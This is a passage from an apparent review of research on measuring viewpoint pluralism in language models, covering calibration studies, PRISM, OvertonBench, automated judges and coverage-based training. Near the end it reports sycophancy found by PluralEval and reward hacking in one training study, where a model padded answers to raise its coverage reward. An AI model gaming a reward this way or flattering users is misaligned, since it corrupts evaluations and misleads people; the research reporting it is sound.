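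Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, instead corrected the models' answers afterwards. They compared 15 models with three surveys, on public health, US opinion and values. For each combination of survey, model, prompt type and readout, they fitted a regression that predicts the human percentage for an option from the model's percentage. If a model tends to give 60% to options that 25% of people choose, the regression lowers such numbers. The researchers then rescaled the corrected percentages to add up to 100% and tested them on questions not used to fit the regression.

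This calibration raised OpinionQA's alignment score in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3% on average, and one to ten example distributions were often enough. The choice of readout also mattered much less afterwards. When the prompt named no group, the average score for the main five models rose from 80.1 to 85.1 (out of 100) for verbalised distributions, and from 64.0 to 84.6 for repeated sampling.

Calibration tended to raise scores for groups that models had matched badly and lower them for groups they had matched well. On the public health survey, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

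Some of the improvement may have little to do with the models' knowledge. The regression adjusts each percentage without taking into account which option it belongs to. If a model's percentages carried no information, the regression would predict about 25% for every option in a four-option question, which is a uniform guess. The results for the values survey look rather like this. With no group named, nine of the 15 combinations of model and readout ended up with the same score, 80.3, after starting between 46.5 and 75.3. A calibrated score can be useful to someone who needs an estimate of public opinion, but it is less informative about the model that produced the original percentages.

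### Forced choices and free text

Röttger and colleagues (2024) objected in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that few people ask a chatbot to choose between options A and D. They studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with political statements. Most earlier studies using the test had forced models to choose one of the listed answers. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced to choose, and that the answers also depended on how the prompt forced a choice and on small changes in wording. The answers changed again when models could respond in open-ended text, which is closer to ordinary use.

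Adding one answer option can also change a study's conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences by making models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues repeated the test with an option to express indifference, the main findings did not replicate. A forced choice can make a slight tendency, or none, look like a firm preference.

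A more realistic task does not necessarily solve the problem. Khan and colleagues also had models judge job applications. They used GPT-4o to rewrite cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and tested which version the models preferred. They varied features such as the rating scale, whether the model had to give reasons, and whether it compared the letters or rated them separately. The models' preferences were unstable here too.

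Meister and colleagues accept that multiple choice can hide nuance and that models sometimes express different opinions in free text. They kept the format because free text is hard to score. Models may refuse to write at length about controversial subjects, nobody knows exactly how users bring up such subjects, and automated graders are biased too. Fixed options also let them compare models directly with thousands of existing human answers.

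How much the objection matters depends on what a study claims. Multiple choice suits a researcher who wants to simulate a poll, because choosing from a list is the task itself. A claim that a chatbot pushes its users towards liberal views needs evidence from free text, because that is what those users read. Even a perfect match on a poll would leave part of the question open. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can reproduce how often people give an answer without reproducing their reasons for it.

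### What a study should report

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting results on pluralism. A study should state:

- which kind of pluralism it claims to measure
- the reference population and how the survey sampled it
- how the researchers collected the human judgements and the candidate answers
- how they obtained the model's answers or probabilities
- which metric tests the claim
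- for any claim about a subgroup, the number of respondents and the uncertainty, alongside the overall score.

They want researchers to report how they obtained the model's answers, including the order of the options, the prompt format, the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) and the number of samples. They treat log-probabilities, sampled answers and verbalised percentages as different quantities that researchers should not use interchangeably. They also recommend carrying the human survey's sampling error through to the final result.

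These rules would let a reader see that GPT-4's 0.550 and 0.229 come from different readouts. A reader could still miss a case like Mongolia's, because a study could report everything on the list without comparing its scores to a uniform guess. That comparison needs only the human data, so adding it would take almost no work. Liu and colleagues recommend that studies that simulate opinions also report how often the model's most likely answer agrees with the top answer in the distribution that the study scores.

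## From polls to people's own conversations and views, 2024 to 2026

Polls fix the questions and the possible answers in advance. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) instead let people choose what to discuss with a model and rate its replies. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and the US that roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In late 2023 these people held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

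Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a model to behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about subjects that people around them disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with their favourite. An ID links each rating to the rater's profile, so researchers can rank the models separately for any group.

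The rankings changed with the raters. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among participants in Africa. The rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these differences may be noise, because the top ten models were barely distinguishable in random samples of 100 participants.

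Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. A panel of 100 white Americans appeared to serve the whole US sample at least as well as a representative panel of 100 Americans, but it left non-white participants worse off. No panel could have picked a model that was most people's favourite, because even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if choices were random.

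PRISM is limited by its participants, who all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and by its models, which date from 2023. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings, but this left little room for more than one view. A high rating also doesn't show that an answer represented the rater's opinion. Refusals lowered scores and longer answers raised them, although the style features that Kirk and colleagues measured explained only 6% of the variation.

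### Many answers or one longer answer

If no single reply suits most people, a model could vary its reply from one time to the next or include several views in one reply. Training a model as an assistant seems to affect these two abilities in opposite ways.

Sorensen and colleagues tested how such training affects the spread of a model's answers. They compared base models with their further-trained versions on GlobalOpinionQA, measuring the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and people's answers, averaged over five prompts.

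| Model | US: before | US: after | Japan: before | Japan: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Every model's answers moved away from the human answers and became less varied. A personality questionnaire gave the same result for every model except GPT-3, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the two GPT-3 versions are a matching pair. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a base model learns to produce each answer about as often as it occurs in the training text, and nothing in the later training preserves those proportions.

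Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, replied that a model's answers can vary less and still present as many views, if each answer contains more of them. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 contentious yes-or-no questions. The average answer was 37 words long for the base model and 412 for the chat model. The chat model's repeated answers to a question also shared about twice as much vocabulary as the base model's.

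To test whether the chat model had lost anything useful, Lake and colleagues compared each of its answers to 50 open-ended questions with five answers from the base model. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer already contained, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful.

They then had GPT-4 classify answers to the yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its stance often changed between samples. The chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent. So distributional pluralism fell, while Overton pluralism, which means presenting the range of reasonable views, rose. This is compatible with the results of Sorensen and colleagues, who had measured only distributional pluralism.

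The evidence for the rise is weaker than it looks. "Both" is not always the better answer, for example to the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. The categories also don't allow for a third position, and GPT-4 was used to judge which missing content was unhelpful. Nobody asked people whether the longer answers included their own view.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did ask them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions: 45 that PRISM participants had put to models, on subjects such as religion and family, and 15 on US politics. They recruited 1,208 people in the US, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, participants did three things:

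1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, a platform for large online discussions, then grouped people who had voted alike. Each group stands for one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group rates the answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over the questions. A weighted version counts each group by its size.

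Suppose 60 people answer the question about car-free streets and rate one model's answer as follows:

| Group | People | Average rating | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 30 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Expand with exemptions | 18 | 3.9 | No |
| Keep car access | 12 | 2.6 | No |

The answer covers one viewpoint in three, so its coverage is 0.33. The covered group contains half the people, so the weighted coverage is 0.50.

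Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ran from 0.350 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarise as 0.35 to 0.41. Only Gemma differed reliably from the average. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17, while combining the viewpoints covered by all eight models would score 0.69. On the weighted version, a model that always covered only the largest group would score 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 beat that, with 0.53.

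The ranking depends heavily on the questions:

| Model | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.350 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.417 |

DeepSeek V3 scored lowest of all eight models on politics and highest on the PRISM questions. This probably explains why a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini, came first in an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 people and 30 questions, all political. In the larger study, o4-mini also came first on the political questions.

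### How much depends on the grouping and the threshold

If the algorithm had split the 12 people who want to keep car access into two groups of six, and neither group felt represented, coverage in the example would be 0.25 instead of 0.33, even though the model's answer and everyone's ratings would be the same.

In the real data on gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints among about 60 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.15, but those two groups contained 82% of the participants. The other 11 can have had only about one person each, which is too few to be the "significant part of the population" in the definition of a reasonable view.

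However, tiny groups don't explain all the low scores. The weighted scores, which such groups barely affect, average only 0.48. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered no group.

The larger groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion. Of the statements they voted on from their own group, participants agreed with 85% and disagreed with 6%. Of those from other groups, they agreed with 49% and disagreed with 38%.

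Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered when a majority of the people who hold it feel represented, but they test this by comparing the group's average rating with a threshold of 4. If six people in a group of ten give a rating of 5 and the other four give a 2, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint doesn't count as covered. The threshold is also a choice, and lowering it in steps to 3.6 left the same three models on top but changed the order of some of the others.

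### The automated judge

Asking 1,208 people about every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues built an automated judge for the political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts a participant's rating of an answer from the view that person wrote and their ratings of other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the person's other ratings.

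The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and the human ones. The researchers calculated this by replacing one model's human ratings with predictions, ranking all eight models again, and repeating this for each model. Seven of the eight models kept their human ratings every time, so each new ranking was likely to agree with the human one. Ranking the eight predicted scores directly against the eight human scores gives a correlation of only 0.26. The judge's biggest error is on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on the human scores and first on the judge's. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68.

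This makes the scores for newer models uncertain. The judge gave Grok 4 a score of 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, which would be the lowest of the 11 models. But it had overrated Claude by 0.10, and an error of that size would move any of the three by several places in the ranking. In June 2026 the project website of Poole-Dayan and colleagues still listed only the original eight models, none newer than spring 2025.

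### Coverage and political neutrality

A bland, centrist answer may seem neutral to readers while leaving out most of the views they hold. OvertonBench takes its political questions from Model Slant, a study in which people compared pairs of answers for political bias, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare coverage with perceived neutrality on seven models. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage and ranked as the second most slanted model in Model Slant.

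A correlation of this size across only seven models could easily be due to chance. The o4-mini result shows that the two measures can disagree, but not that developers must give up one to get the other.

### Views from crowd discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, which takes its viewpoints from what people have already written. It splits crowd responses to a question into single claims, removes overlaps, and checks how many of the claims a model's answer covers. A model does the checking, so testing a new system requires no new participants. However, people who join a discussion are not a representative sample of any population, and an answer can include a claim without the claim's supporters feeling fairly represented.

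Mundada and colleagues found that coverage dropped when the user revealed a belief. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. OvertonBench's questions are meant to be neutral and don't reveal the user's opinion, so a model could score well on the benchmark and still give a one-sided answer to someone who has made their opinion clear.

*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from structured debates and Reddit discussions, found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments. A model with this weakness that is used to grade answers could count one view stated twice as two views.

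Models can also cover most of the points people make but in the wrong proportions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared people's reviews of 100 books with reviews written by models, using an algorithm to group sentences that make similar points. Across many generated reviews, some models made nearly the full range of points that people made, but they made the rarer ones much less often.

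### Coverage as a goal

Coverage needs to be paired with validity, the share of an answer's views that people actually hold. OvertonBench doesn't check validity, so an answer could include several invented positions without losing points unless raters disliked them. It also gives no credit for saying how common each view is, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a remedy for false balance.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) tested five open-weight models repeatedly on creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. It measured coverage, the share of human responses that had a similar model response, and the share of model responses that fell within the human range. Both measures matter because raising one can lower the other. On the unusual-uses task, making the models' output more random raised coverage from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered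 the share within the human range from 0.97 to 0.92.

Yang and colleagues also scored a second group of people against the first and got a coverage of 0.89, which is a more realistic target than 1. OvertonBench has no such human baseline, and nobody knows whether a well-written answer of ordinary length could get an average rating of 4 from every group.

Developers can already train models for coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) reward a model for the share of reference views that its answer matches, with smaller rewards for keeping its views distinct and following a set format. When they removed the reward for distinctness, the answers kept getting longer during training. Fu and colleagues call this reward hacking because the model was raising its coverage by writing more instead of finding new views.

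Their reward still doesn't penalize views that match none of the reference views. Suppose there are five reference views. One answer lists four views and matches three, for a coverage of 0.6 and a validity of 0.75. Another lists ten distinct views and matches four, for a coverage of 0.8 and a validity of 0.4. The second answer gets the higher coverage reward, although six of its ten views match no reference view.

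A language model wrote the reference views and people checked them afterwards, so they are not a record of public opinion either. On a test built from the same source, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 47.2, while GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when prompted to give several views. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, which uses views that came from people, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, by 0.441 to 0.428, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The training still helped there, since the same Qwen3 model scored only 0.337 with prompting alone.

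Tests of coverage remain rare. Wu and Bodhwani searched the literature up to October 2026 and sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they address and the people they use as a reference. Some papers count more than once, which gives 38 entries:

| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

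OvertonBench, PluralEval and the training study by Fu and colleagues are three of the four Overton entries. None of the four entries measures coverage separately by country or subgroup, so they can't show whether a model covers the range of views in one country better than in another. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that would put the same question to well-sampled groups and ask each group which views it considers defensible. A view would count for a group only if people in that group supported it, not because a stereotype links the two.
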